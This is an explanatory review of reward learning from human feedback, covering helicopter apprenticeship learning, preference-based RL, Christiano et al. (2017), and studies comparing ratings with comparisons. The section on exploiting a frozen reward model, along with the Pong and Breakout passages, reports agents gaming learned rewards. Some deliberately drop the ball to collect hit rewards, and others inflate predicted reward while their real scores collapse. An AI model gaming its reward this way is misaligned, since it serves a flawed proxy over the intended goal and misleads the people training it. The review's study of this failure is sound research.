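In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) first tried to infer reward weights for 24 features, such as errors in position and sudden changes in the controls. They report that the intermediate weights the algorithm tried were often unsafe to fly. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee doesn't cover intermediate policies, which is harmless in a simulator but not when each policy controls a real helicopter. The researchers therefore adjusted the weights by hand, looking for the features on which the helicopter differed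 most from the pilot.

For harder manoeuvres, Abbeel, Coates and Ng inferred the path the pilot was trying to fly. In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (2010), they describe collecting about ten demonstrations of each manoeuvre or airshow and using roughly the best five. Averaging these demonstrations moment by moment would not work. If the pilot reaches the top of a loop after two seconds on one flight and three on another, the average is a flattened loop that he never flew and that the helicopter may be unable to fly.

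The algorithm instead treats each flight as a distorted recording of one hidden path. The pilot may fly parts of it faster or slower, drift slowly to one side and make random errors. The algorithm alternates between two calculations:

- Given its current estimate of the path, it stretches or compresses each flight in time to fit.
- Given this alignment, it estimates the path again, requiring that the path obey a model of how the helicopter moves.

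The researchers could also add what they knew about a manoeuvre, for example that a flip should stay in one place. A standard control method then flew the helicopter using a reward function that penalised deviations from the path.

On its first attempt at an airshow of many manoeuvres in quick succession, the helicopter had a typical position error of 3.29 metres. Improving the model of its movement with data from its own flights reduced this to 1.75 metres. The helicopter usually followed the inferred path more consistently than the pilot did, and he agreed that it flew better than he had in his demonstrations. These measurements use the inferred path as the standard, and the pilot's view is one expert's opinion, but the method also did better than writing paths by hand. The researchers had tried many times to specify a path for the "tic-toc", in which the helicopter swings like an upside-down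 pendulum with its tail towards the ground, and failed, but the helicopter flew it on the first attempt with the inferred path.

The learner could improve on its teacher because the teacher's errors varied from flight to flight and largely cancelled out. If he had drifted two metres to the left at the same point every time, the algorithm would have had little basis for treating the drift as a mistake, unless the researchers had specified that it was one.

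The result is weaker evidence about inferring rewards. Abbeel and colleagues distinguish their method, which extracts a path, from inverse reinforcement learning, which extracts a reward function. They chose the penalties for leaving the path themselves, and a wide range of penalties worked.

### When demonstrations fall short

People can't demonstrate some tasks. Nobody has learned to steer all eighteen joints of a six-legged robot in real time, for example. A helicopter doesn't move like a human body either, but Oku was exceptionally skilled at flying it with a transmitter designed for human hands. The helicopter project suggests a partial answer for tasks that engineers can divide up. In a manoeuvre called "chaos", the helicopter flips over repeatedly while spinning rapidly around its vertical axis. The pilot demonstrated only the flips, and the researchers programmed the spin. For other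 tasks, such as getting a simulated figure to run, people can judge the behaviour instead of demonstrating it, as The Gradient notes.

A learner may also have difficulty surpassing its demonstrator, since matching her feature counts guarantees only about equal performance. Averaging out her errors can help, as it did with the helicopter. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, require only that no small change would improve a demonstration, so the expert need not have found the best solution overall.

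Later methods also ask someone to rank the demonstrations. They fit a reward function that gives higher totals to the better-ranked runs, then look for behaviour that scores higher than any of them. Suppose a clumsy driver takes 10, 8 and 6 moves to get round the flower bed, and ranks the shorter runs higher. A function that subtracts a point per move fits her ranking, and a robot that maximises it should find a shorter route than any she showed. But the shortest route crosses the flower bed in two moves. None of her runs touched the flower bed, so the ranking contains no evidence that she minds the robot crossing it. To provide that evidence, she would have to add a run that crosses it and rank that run last.

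The hardest limitation to overcome is that people may not demonstrate what they want from a machine. Someone who speeds may still want her robot taxi to obey the speed limit. She can act out the behaviour she wants, as Abbeel and Ng's driver did with styles that were presumably not his own. This works if she knows what she wants and can do it herself. But a driver with human reactions can't show how closely a faster-reacting car could safely follow another. She can still watch the car and say which of two drives she prefers, and researchers later combined demonstrations with such comparisons on Atari games.

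## Learning from comparisons: the route to Christiano et al. (2017)

In 2011, two research groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning, which sets the agent's goal through comparisons or rankings instead of numerical rewards. Kaufmann and colleagues trace today's methods of learning from human feedback to the work of these two groups.

### Ranking robots instead of scoring them

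Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag wrote *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011) with swarms of small robots in mind. They explain that the computation needed to simulate a swarm grows faster than the swarm's size, and that real robots differ slightly from one another, so the robots have to learn by acting in the real world. An expert can hardly write a reward function for a swarm or demonstrate what it should do, but as they point out in *APRIL* (2012), she can often still rank the behaviours she sees.

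Their 2011 method repeats four steps:

1. The robot tries out a policy.
2. The expert ranks it against earlier ones.
3. The program fits a function that predicts how highly she would rank any policy.
4. The program searches for a policy with a high prediction, plus a bonus for reaching states that earlier policies did not visit, and the robot tries it next.

They tested this on one robot in a maze and on two robots that interacted.

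In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, Cheng and colleagues (2011) wanted to widen the range of feedback an agent can learn from. In a longer account of the same work, *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) note that numerical rewards are not readily available in many real problems. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) give cancer treatment as an example in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. A doctor wants to avoid a patient's death above all else, but an infinitely negative reward breaks standard algorithms, so someone has to choose an arbitrary finite one, and the best policy may depend on that choice.

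Cheng and colleagues' program compares actions by trying each one from a given state, following its current policy afterwards, and recording which action led to the better run. It then trains a classifier for each pair of actions to predict which would do better in other states, and the new policy takes the action that wins the most of these predicted comparisons. In the garden, the program would try going up and going right from the starting point, and learn that up is better but not by how much.

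### Short clips from the same starting point

Judging whole runs takes a lot of an expert's time. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) replaced whole runs with pairs of short clips that start from the same situation. Clips lasted ten steps in three of their four test tasks. In the fourth, riding a bicycle, they lasted 300 steps, which came to only a few seconds because the simulator's steps were so short.

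Their program assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind and tends to prefer the clip closer to what this policy would have done. It assigns a probability to each possible target policy and updates these probabilities after every answer. To choose a question, one version of the program draws two policies that are still plausible and looks for a situation in which they would behave very differently. The expert's answer then counts against at least one of them. Choosing questions deliberately could be much more efficient than choosing them at random.

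Wilson and colleagues, though, wrote a program to answer these questions in place of a person. The program had access to the target policy, compared the clips with it and made occasional errors. They also point out that Cheng and colleagues' method relied on a known reward function and did not question an expert.

A 2015 experiment by Kupcsik and others, described by Wirth and colleagues, did involve people. A robot arm learned to hand them a bottle, in some cases while they were running, and they judged the handovers. Performance improved steadily and levelled off after about 80 updates, but Wirth and colleagues could not establish how many comparisons this took or how close the result came to the best possible handover. So there was still little evidence that comparisons from real people could train an agent to do anything complicated.

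### Three processes side by side

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, provided much stronger evidence. The researchers, from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain, combined comparisons with deep neural networks and had people supply the answers. One network is the policy and another is the reward model. Three processes run at the same time:

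1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more predicted reward.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour and sends them to a person, who compares them.
3. The program fits the reward model to the comparisons it has collected, and the agent starts using the new predictions.

Each clip lasts one to two seconds. The person can choose either clip, call it a tie or say that she can't tell. The program counts a tie as half a vote for each clip and throws away the "can't tell" answers.

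The agent doesn't wait for the person, who judges a recording and can take as long as she likes. This solves the reaction-time problem in TAMER and COACH. The program still has to work out which moment in the clip she liked, but on Atari games each clip has only 25 steps.

The predicted reward for a given action changes as the reward model learns, so Christiano and colleagues chose reinforcement learning algorithms that cope well with changing rewards. They used an actor-critic method for Atari games and, for simulated robots, a method that limits how much each update changes the policy.

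### From answers to rewards

To turn answers like "the left one" into a reward function, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each clip a score and assumes that the person is more likely to choose the clip with the higher score, but not certain to. Here, the score R is the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps in the clip:

$$P(\text{first clip preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

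If the predicted rewards add up to 2 in the first clip and 1 in the second, the predicted probability that the person chooses the first is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%. If the sums are equal, the probability is 50%. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often each will win.

The formula implies that people almost never make mistakes when the difference is large. With sums of 10 and 0, it predicts that a person will choose the worse clip about once in 22,000 comparisons. But a tired person can press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. With sums of 2 and 1, the predicted chance of choosing the better clip then becomes 0.9 × 73% + 5%, or 71%.

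The program adjusts the reward model to make the answers it received as probable as possible. It does this by minimising a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's answer:

| Sums of predicted rewards | Penalty if she picks the first clip | Penalty if she picks the second clip |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.35 | 1.23 |
| 10 and 0 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 10 and 0, without the allowance for random answers | 0.00005 | 10.00 |

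The allowance for rater error limits the loss on any single answer to about 3. Without it, one mistake on an easy question could badly distort the model.

When the person prefers the first clip, the program raises the predicted rewards in that clip and lowers them in the other. At first, this also credits steps that had nothing to do with her choice. If she likes a clip of Pong because the agent hits the ball, the predicted rewards for the moments before and after the hit rise too. These errors average out over many comparisons, because similar moments also appear in clips she rejects, while hits keep appearing in clips she prefers. TAMER relied on the same kind of averaging to handle late key presses.

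Comparisons between clips of the same length can't determine whether a constant has been added to the reward for every step, because the constant changes both clips' sums equally and leaves the predictions the same. In a task that ends, however, adding a constant can change the best policy. If every reward in the garden goes up by 2, the detour earns 14.2 with γ at 0.9, while pacing up and down forever earns 20.

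Christiano and colleagues removed variable endings from their tasks because an ending can give away information about the goal. For example, an agent might learn that falling over is bad just because the run stops. The change also makes the added number harmless, because every policy then collects it for the same number of steps. Knox and Stone had made their tasks continuous to deal with a similar problem, trainers' bias towards praise.

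### Choosing which clips to show

A person can't compare every pair of clips, so the program tries to pick informative ones. It trains three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and uses the average of their outputs as the reward. It then collects ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and shows the person the pairs on which the models' predictions differ most.

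Suppose the three models give the first clip in one pair a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning, and the first clip in another pair 85%, 80% and 75%. The program asks about the first pair, because any answer will go against at least one model's prediction.

Christiano et al. (2017) chose which pairs of clips to show people by how much the reward models disagreed about them. They call this method a crude approximation, and in some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Disagreement is probably an unreliable guide to which comparisons are useful. The models may disagree because a clip is confusing, and then the person may not be able to judge it either.

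### Robots, games and a backflip

The researchers first used tasks with a known reward function, which they hid from the agent and used to measure its success. They compared training from human answers with training from simulated answers calculated from the true reward, and with ordinary reinforcement learning that received the true reward at every step.

On eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, 700 comparisons were enough to come close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on a task with a four-legged robot, where they were better. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this guided learning better than a similar bonus in the original reward function.

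With 1,400 simulated answers, the agents did slightly better on average than agents that received the true reward, even though the answers contained only part of the information in that reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model also rewards behaviour that usually leads to success, giving the agent earlier guidance. They add that changes to the scale of the rewards, or to the method of encouraging exploration, might explain the difference. One of the paper's reviewers for NIPS (now NeurIPS) found the explanation unsatisfying and asked for a more rigorous analysis.

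The seven Atari games were harder. The table shows how agents that learned from simulated comparisons did against agents that learned from the game's reward:

| Game | Result with simulated comparisons |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | equal or close with 3,300 comparisons |
| Seaquest, Qbert | close in the end, but slower |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | substantial improvement, but never equal |
| Enduro | difficult to learn |

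With 5,500 human comparisons, results on most games were similar to or slightly worse than those with simulated comparisons. Human answers were often about as useful as 40% fewer simulated ones. A longer version of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* suggests that people made mistakes, that different people judged the same run inconsistently, and that their uneven working times produced too many answers about the same stage of training.

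In Enduro, a racing game, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it gets little reward to learn from. People gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their feedback beat one trained with the same algorithm on the game's own reward. In Qbert, the agent with human feedback never got past the first level. The researchers suspect that short clips of the game, in which a character hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colour, are confusing.

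These tests show that people can communicate a goal efficiently, but the goal was already well defined. The instructions for one robot were close to a reward function written in words, since they told people to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right and to use height to break ties.

The more interesting test used behaviours with no existing reward function. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips, land upright and repeat. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons. A car in Enduro learned to stay level with other cars after about 1,300, although changes in the background disrupted this. The researchers gave the feedback themselves and judged the results from videos, so the success rates are unknown. But the backflip comparisons produced a working reward function that would have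 been difficult to write by hand.

### Five hours instead of nine hundred

The Atari agents trained for 50 million steps. At 15 steps a second, a person who supplied the reward directly would have to watch for about 926 hours, or 23 weeks of full-time work. In the experiments, people spent three to five seconds on each comparison and between half an hour and five hours on each task.

The 5,500 pairs of clips contain 275,000 steps, about half of one percent of the agent's experience. The reward model supplies the reward for the rest. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 comparisons cost about $36, and the computing for one run cost about $25. The researchers concluded that reducing the number of comparisons much further would save little money.

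Most of this saving comes from the reward model and would not require comparisons. A designer could fit a reward model to ratings of recorded clips and train the agent on its predictions. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people gave them more consistently than scores. An experiment with simulated feedback gave mixed results on whether comparisons or scores are easier to learn from.

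Using clips instead of single images also saved time, because people need a moment to understand the situation in even a very short clip. Christiano and colleagues found that the reward model learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per image. They tried to use the shortest clips for which people spent most of their time watching and judging instead of working out what was happening.

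### Do people compare rewards or prospects?

The Bradley-Terry formula adds up the rewards within each clip. It therefore assumes that people judge only what happens in the clip and ignore what will probably happen next. Another NIPS reviewer suspected that people judge something closer to value, meaning how promising the situation looks.

In the garden, suppose one clip shows the robot going up from the start and then right, towards the door, and another shows it going up and then back down. The robot doesn't reach the door or the flowers in either clip, so both have a true reward of 0. Most people would still prefer the first. The reward model then learns that the square above the flowers is rewarding in itself. This can help the robot find the door, but if the predicted reward is large enough, the robot could also keep collecting it by moving in and out of that square, in the same kind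 of loop that trapped agents trained on praise.

To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues told people to judge only what they saw and not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation. This advice is hard to follow when the clips start from different situations, as they nearly always did. Wirth and colleagues write that they know of no algorithm that can handle such comparisons, because the person may prefer a clip for its starting point instead of for what the agent did. Christiano and colleagues say that theirs can. Their results support this on most tasks, although the method cannot tell whether a person was judging the starting point or the agent's behavior.

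### Why the questions have to continue

Christiano and colleagues also tested collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

The reward model had learned only part of the goal. A beginner at Pong loses many points and wins few, so early clips probably contain plenty of evidence that missing the ball is bad but little that getting it past the opponent is good. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that the early comparisons did not cover, where the model's predictions may be wrong. New comparisons can correct those predictions. The program therefore collects many comparisons at the start, before the agent has learned anything, and then continues at a decreasing rate.

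Kreutzer and colleagues' reward model for eBay translations had no such correction, because it learned from a fixed log of old ratings.

### Adding demonstrations

Comparisons help only if some clips show better behavior than others. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring at all. An agent that moves at random produces clips that are equally bad, so comparing them doesn't help it learn which moves to make. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, also estimate that comparisons provide only a few hundred bits of information an hour, which makes learning from them slow.

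They added demonstrations from an expert game tester, who had played each of nine games three to nine times. The agent first learned to imitate the tester. It then improved through comparisons, as in the 2017 method, while continuing to learn from the demonstrations. In some experiments, the program created extra comparisons by pairing the agent's early clips with clips of the tester and marking the tester's as better.

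Most of the experiments used simulated answers. Together, demonstrations and comparisons beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games. In Pong and Enduro, the agents also outplayed the tester. The effect of adding demonstrations to comparisons depended on the game:

| Game | Effect of demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye | without them, no progress at all |
| Hero | without them, more comparisons did not help |
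| Qbert | better results with about 1,100 comparisons than with 6,800 and no demonstrations |
| Enduro | harmful, because the tester played fairly badly |
| The other four games | no clear benefit |

Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. This is plausible because the tester's runs of Montezuma's Revenge lasted about 20 minutes in total, while 6,800 comparisons take about nine hours. However, this saving depends on having a skilled player, a requirement that comparisons were supposed to remove.

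The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm also made a large difference. Without demonstrations, Ibarz and colleagues' agent scored 1,600 in Enduro, where the 2017 algorithm had scored 0 with simulated comparisons. In BeamRider it scored about 3,000, compared with 10,000 in 2017. A poor result may therefore not be caused by the human feedback. Ibarz and colleagues also dropped the three reward models, because choosing clips by disagreement among them worked no better than random selection and slowed training.

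### Mistakes and misleading answers

Ibarz and colleagues also ran experiments with paid workers who had no experience of reinforcement learning. The workers gave the wrong answer 5% to 10% of the time. The assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time implies a 5% error rate, since half of random answers are right, so the assumption was roughly correct but a little optimistic. Tests with simulated errors suggest that this much noise does little harm in most games. Montezuma's Revenge was an exception, probably because few of its clips contain any reward, so each wrong answer matters more.

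People's ideas about good play caused more trouble. Human answers produced clearly worse agents than simulated ones in three games:

- In Montezuma's Revenge, people punished the character's death, which costs no points. The agent became passive.
- In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent sometimes found it worthwhile to drop the ball, because it could then score an easy hit when play restarted.

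The second case closely resembles a positive reward cycle, with predicted reward in place of praise. The ball comes back after every miss, so the agent can again collect the reward for hitting it. Ibarz and colleagues also found that people preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This preference trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour instead of encouraging it to explore. They cite MacGlashan and colleagues' earlier argument that people are bad at guiding a learner by shaping its reward. Replacing ratings with comparisons did not remove this problem, though one human run per setting is too few to show how common it is.

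Comparisons also don't show how much better one clip is than another. A clip worth 100 points beats one worth 10, just as a clip worth 11 does. The model can learn the size of the difference only if the comparisons include enough intermediate cases. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that has to surface for air and deliver divers. The comparisons did not capture how much more the divers were worth than shooting enemies, and the agent never learned to surface. Removing the endings made this worse, because the agent could earn more by continuing to shoot than it lost from the small penalty when a game ended.

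### Exploiting a finished reward model

To test whether human feedback can stop once a reward model works, Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from their most successful runs, stopped updating them, and trained new agents on the models' predictions.

No new agent did significantly better than the agents that had learned alongside a changing model. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. Their predicted reward kept rising while their game scores collapsed, because they had found behaviour to which the model wrongly assigned high reward. The earlier agents had presumably never tried this behaviour, or people would have had a chance to reject it.

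Knox and Stone's mountain car agents had shown the same pattern six years earlier with fixed models of people's ratings. An agent can find and exploit errors in a reward model whether the model was trained on ratings or comparisons.

Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. If the model is still learning, the agent's new trick soon appears in the clips, people mark it as bad, and the predicted reward falls. Performance still dropped temporarily, especially when the answers were noisy. The remedy also depends on people recognising the trick within 1.7 seconds of video. That is reasonable to expect when an Atari character keeps repeating a useless movement, but people could miss a mistake that becomes visible only much later.

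### Where the method came from

Like TAMER, the 2017 method fits a function to human judgements and lets an agent act on its predictions, but Christiano and colleagues describe a different origin. They write that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two papers by Akrour and colleagues, from 2012 and 2014, and that their way of asking questions closely follows Wilson and colleagues. They changed both methods. Akrour and colleagues had people compare whole runs, which would take about ten times as long per comparison as the short clips used in 2017. Wilson and colleagues needed a simulator that could restart from any situation, and assumed that the reward depended on the distance to a target policy.

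Christiano et al. (2017) mention TAMER mainly as a contrast. They note that it also learns from human feedback, but that it uses ratings, requires the person to watch the agent act, and had worked on tasks that an agent can learn orders of magnitude faster. The longer version of the paper cites TAMER, the prosthetic arm study and COACH, but not Cobot, Sophie's Kitchen or Advise.

Two of the three NIPS reviewers saw Christiano et al. (2017) as a small step beyond earlier preference-based work. One considered the extension trivial, and the other described a 2016 method by Wirth and others as closely related. None of the three mentioned TAMER. Wirth and colleagues' survey likewise groups the 2017 method with Akrour's, as a way of learning a reward-like function from comparisons of behaviour. Akrour co-wrote that survey and had a stake in the connection, but Christiano and colleagues also acknowledge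 it.

Citations show only what researchers chose to acknowledge. Christiano and colleagues could have taken ideas from TAMER without saying so, particularly the idea of predicting human judgements instead of asking for each one. But they did not need TAMER for that idea, because Akrour and colleagues' 2011 method already did this with rankings.

Research on ratings did contribute one identifiable part of the method, the selection of clips, though this later proved the least useful part. Christiano and colleagues describe their selection as similar to a 2014 method by Daniel and others, and Wirth and colleagues point out that this earlier method learned from numerical ratings of an agent's behaviour. The prosthetic arm and similar systems made a more general contribution. Christiano and colleagues list the arm among earlier work on human ratings and rankings, and they say their method was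 meant to overcome the cost of using human feedback directly as reward.

Christiano and colleagues spoke of learning from preferences. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the term "reinforcement learning from human feedback", or RLHF, to publications from 2021 and 2022. The term at first referred to learning from comparisons, but researchers have since widened it to include ratings, corrections and written comments. TAMER and COACH fit this wider definition, which may be one reason people take them for ancestors of the 2017 method.

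## Experiments that tried both ratings and comparisons

The usual explanation for the move from ratings to comparisons is that people compare more reliably than they rate. One rater may be stricter than another, and a rater's standards may change during a session, but comparisons don't require a shared scale. Kreutzer and colleagues cite work by Thurstone from 1927 for this idea.

Comparisons have drawbacks too. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, while a five-point rating can carry up to 2.3 bits and requires watching only one clip. The choice also doesn't show how much better the preferred clip is. White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add that someone who compares two terrible clips has no way to say that both are terrible, so her choice doesn't show how far the program still is from what she wants.

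Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over ratings mainly because they found people more consistent when comparing, especially on simulated robot tasks, but *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* gives no figures for this. A few experiments have since used both ratings and comparisons on the same task.

### Perfect scores for robots and games

Christiano and colleagues tested whether a reward model learns better from comparisons or from scores. They replaced the person with a program that had access to the true reward. In one version the program compared two clips, and in the other it gave the exact total reward of a single clip, which the reward model learned to predict.

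Comparisons worked much better than ratings on the simulated robots, with 700 judgements per task. On the Atari games, with 5,500 judgements, the two often gave very different results, but neither was consistently better.

Totals worked worse than comparisons on the robot tasks, even though an exact total contains more information. Christiano and colleagues think this is because rewards on those tasks vary greatly in size. If most clips earn less than 10 and one earns 1,000, a model that misses the large total by 10% has a squared error of 10,000, as much as if it had missed 400 ordinary clips by 5 each. Training therefore concentrates on the large total. With comparisons, the model only has to predict which total is higher. On Atari, the researchers had reduced the rewards roughly to their signs, so the problem did not arise. Human unreliability can't explain the robot result, because the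 simulated judge made no mistakes.

A five-star scale would not produce a total of 1,000 either. The robot result is a good reason not to fit a model to raw scores of very different sizes, but it is weak evidence about ratings from people.

### The same translations, rated and compared

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler measured how reliably people rate and compare translations. They used 400 pairs of English translations of German sentences from TED talks. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations one at a time on a five-point scale, and 14 others chose the better translation in each pair or stated no preference. A quarter of the material appeared twice to measure each person's consistency.

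The agreement figures run from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement:

| | Five-point ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| The same, after adjusting for each rater's scale | 0.28 | – |
| After also dropping inconsistent raters | 0.51 (8 of 16 left) | 0.39 (5 of 14 left) |
| After dropping disputed translations instead | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Raters' agreement with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |

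The adjustment in the second row subtracts a rater's average from each of her ratings and divides the result by a measure of their spread. If one student rates three translations 3, 4 and 5 and another rates them 1, 2 and 3, their adjusted ratings are identical. This removes much of the disagreement that comparisons are supposed to avoid, provided the designer knows who gave each rating. It does not correct for drift, because it uses one average for the whole session.

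In their later overview, Kreutzer and colleagues say the assumption that pairs are easier to judge is false for translation, citing the figures of 0.51 and 0.39. That claim seems too strong. The researchers filtered raters with a different cutoff for each task, keeping half of one group but about a third of the other. Before filtering, ratings and comparisons were equally reliable between raters. People agreed with themselves more often when comparing, but with 30 participants the difference was not statistically significant.

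A tie is still a poor result for comparisons, because the researchers had picked pairs that differed a lot on an automatic quality score. The students found comparing slightly easier than rating, at 5.7 against 4.8 on a scale where 10 meant very easy. Those who compared translations had trouble when the two were similar or equally bad, and those who rated single translations struggled to weigh one kind of error against another.

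The researchers then fitted a reward model to each kind of judgement and used it to train a translation system. The system started with a BLEU score of 27.0:

| Source of the judgements | Trained on ratings | Trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| People | 28.1 | 27.8 |
| Computed from human translations | 28.2 | 27.8 |

Ratings worked slightly better than comparisons even when a program supplied the judgements, so the difference probably has little to do with how reliable the students were. The ratings may have given the model more information, since there were 800 ratings and only 400 pairs. The simulated preferences were also rather weak. If the automatic scores ran from 0 to 1, the formula that turned them into preferences would have given a translation scoring 0.6 only a 57% chance of being preferred to one scoring 0.3.

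The gains came partly from training the reward models on about 90,000 other translations with automatic scores. The researchers drew most of the training examples from this set to keep the models from memorising the few hundred judgements.

### Good and bad clips of robots

White and colleagues returned to simulated robots and designed a reward model for ratings. A person watches a one- to two-second clip and puts it in one of several classes, such as "bad", "OK" and "good". As in the 2017 method, the model predicts a reward for each step of the clip and adds them up. It then scales the totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and divides this range into one interval per class.

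The person's own habits determine where the intervals begin and end. If she calls seven clips out of ten "bad", the boundary goes halfway between the seventh and eighth lowest totals. A harsh rater therefore gets a high boundary, which does much the same job as the adjustment in the translation study. The probability that she puts a clip with total R in class i is

$$Q(i) = \frac{e^{-k(R-b_i)(R-b_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(R-b_j)(R-b_{j+1})}}$$

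The b's are the boundaries, and k reflects how consistently the person rates. With two classes and a boundary at 0.5, a clip with a total of 0.8 has a 57% chance of being "good" if k is 1 and a 95% chance if k is 10. Training adjusts the predicted rewards to make the person's ratings as probable as possible.

The best number of rating classes depended on the task. With simulated raters, a two-legged robot called Walker learned better with more classes, and with five or six it did better than the same robot trained on comparisons. A four-legged robot did better than its comparison-trained version with two or three classes and got worse with more. One of the researchers then rated clips of a running robot, Cheetah, using between two and eight classes, with three runs for each. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. White and colleagues suggest that a person can give each class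 a clear meaning when there are only a few, but not when there are many.

They also recruited 20 people with no experience of these tasks. Seven worked on Cheetah, seven on a swimming robot and six on teaching a one-legged robot to do backflips. Each person spent 30 minutes rating clips and 30 minutes comparing them, in random order. The ratings had only two classes, so each rating also carried at most one bit.

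In White and colleagues' experiments, people gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. On Cheetah, where the two videos in a pair often looked alike, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating. Agents trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. The paper reports a clearer advantage for ratings among the three most successful participants on each task, but this is weak evidence because those participants were selected by their results. For the backflips, the researchers judged the videos themselves.

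In questionnaires, participants described comparing as more demanding and discouraging than rating, but they liked the two methods equally. One preferred comparisons because they were more challenging. The translation students had leaned slightly towards finding rating harder. Sorting robot clips into two classes is probably easier than grading a long sentence on a five-point scale.

The experiment gave both methods the same amount of human time, which is the fairest test for a designer who pays people by the hour. It did not measure whether people were more consistent when rating or when comparing, and White and colleagues expect ratings to become less consistent as people tire over a long session. Their method also does not learn which of two clips rated "good" is better, so they propose starting with ratings and refining the result with comparisons.

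*Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rose, White and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested variations of the method with simulated raters. On Cheetah with two classes, replacing one standard mathematical function inside the neural network raised the score from 130 to almost 300. The strictness of the simulated rater and the value of k also affected performance. Since such choices can change the score this much, a modest lead for ratings or comparisons may be due more to the settings than to the type of feedback.

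Rose and colleagues, who describe their work as unfinished, also explain why extra classes sometimes hurt. Raters usually judge clips early in training, when the robot is moving almost at random, so some classes get many clips and others get almost none. The model then has few examples of "very good" clips.

### Two judgements of the same chatbot answer

For chatbots, the closest comparison of the two methods comes from *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), by researchers mostly at NVIDIA. Three to five people judged each pair of answers to the same prompt. Each person first rated both answers for helpfulness and four other qualities, each on a five-point scale, then said which answer was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both answers.

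On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the raw comparisons scored 0.49. The researchers kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped the pairs on which even these differed widely, which raised agreement to 0.84. Also dropping the pairs that averaged out to a tie raised it to 0.88. The corresponding figure for helpfulness ratings is 0.79. This difference is the best evidence in these experiments that people compare more reliably than they rate, but it isn't strong, because removing the judgements that disagree is bound to raise agreement and the final figure leaves out the pairs that were hardest to tell apart.

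The two signals mostly matched, with a correlation of 0.90 between people's preferences and the difference in helpfulness ratings. That is unsurprising when the same person rates two answers and then immediately compares them. When both answers had the same helpfulness rating, people consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that comparisons capture finer differences, but some of the agreement must be chance. If three people see no difference and each picks an answer at random as "slightly better", all three will agree a quarter of the time. Agreement is even more likely when three similar judgements are chosen from those of four or five people.

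The researchers then trained reward models on each kind of judgement and tested how often they picked the better of two answers in RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 such tasks:

| What the reward model learned from | Score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Which answer was better | 91.5 |
| Which answer was better, with more weight on strong preferences | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

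Plain comparisons did worst. They nearly matched ratings once a "much better" counted three times as much as a "slightly better". Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses everything the person expressed. But "how much better?" is itself a rating on a three-point scale, which generous and strict raters can use differently, like any other scale. Weighting comparisons this way therefore gives up part of their supposed advantage over ratings.

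The models also differ in how a designer can use them. A prediction of 4 from the helpfulness model means a perfectly helpful answer. The final version of the comparison model produced scores from −33.5 to 2.65, which can only be interpreted relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt. A company that wants to discard every answer below a fixed standard needs a model like the helpfulness model.

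### Where each signal did better

| Test | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, robots | simulated | comparisons much better |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | simulated | no consistent winner |
| Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, translations | people and simulated | ratings slightly better for training |
| White and colleagues, Walker and a four-legged robot | simulated | ratings better with a suitable number of classes |
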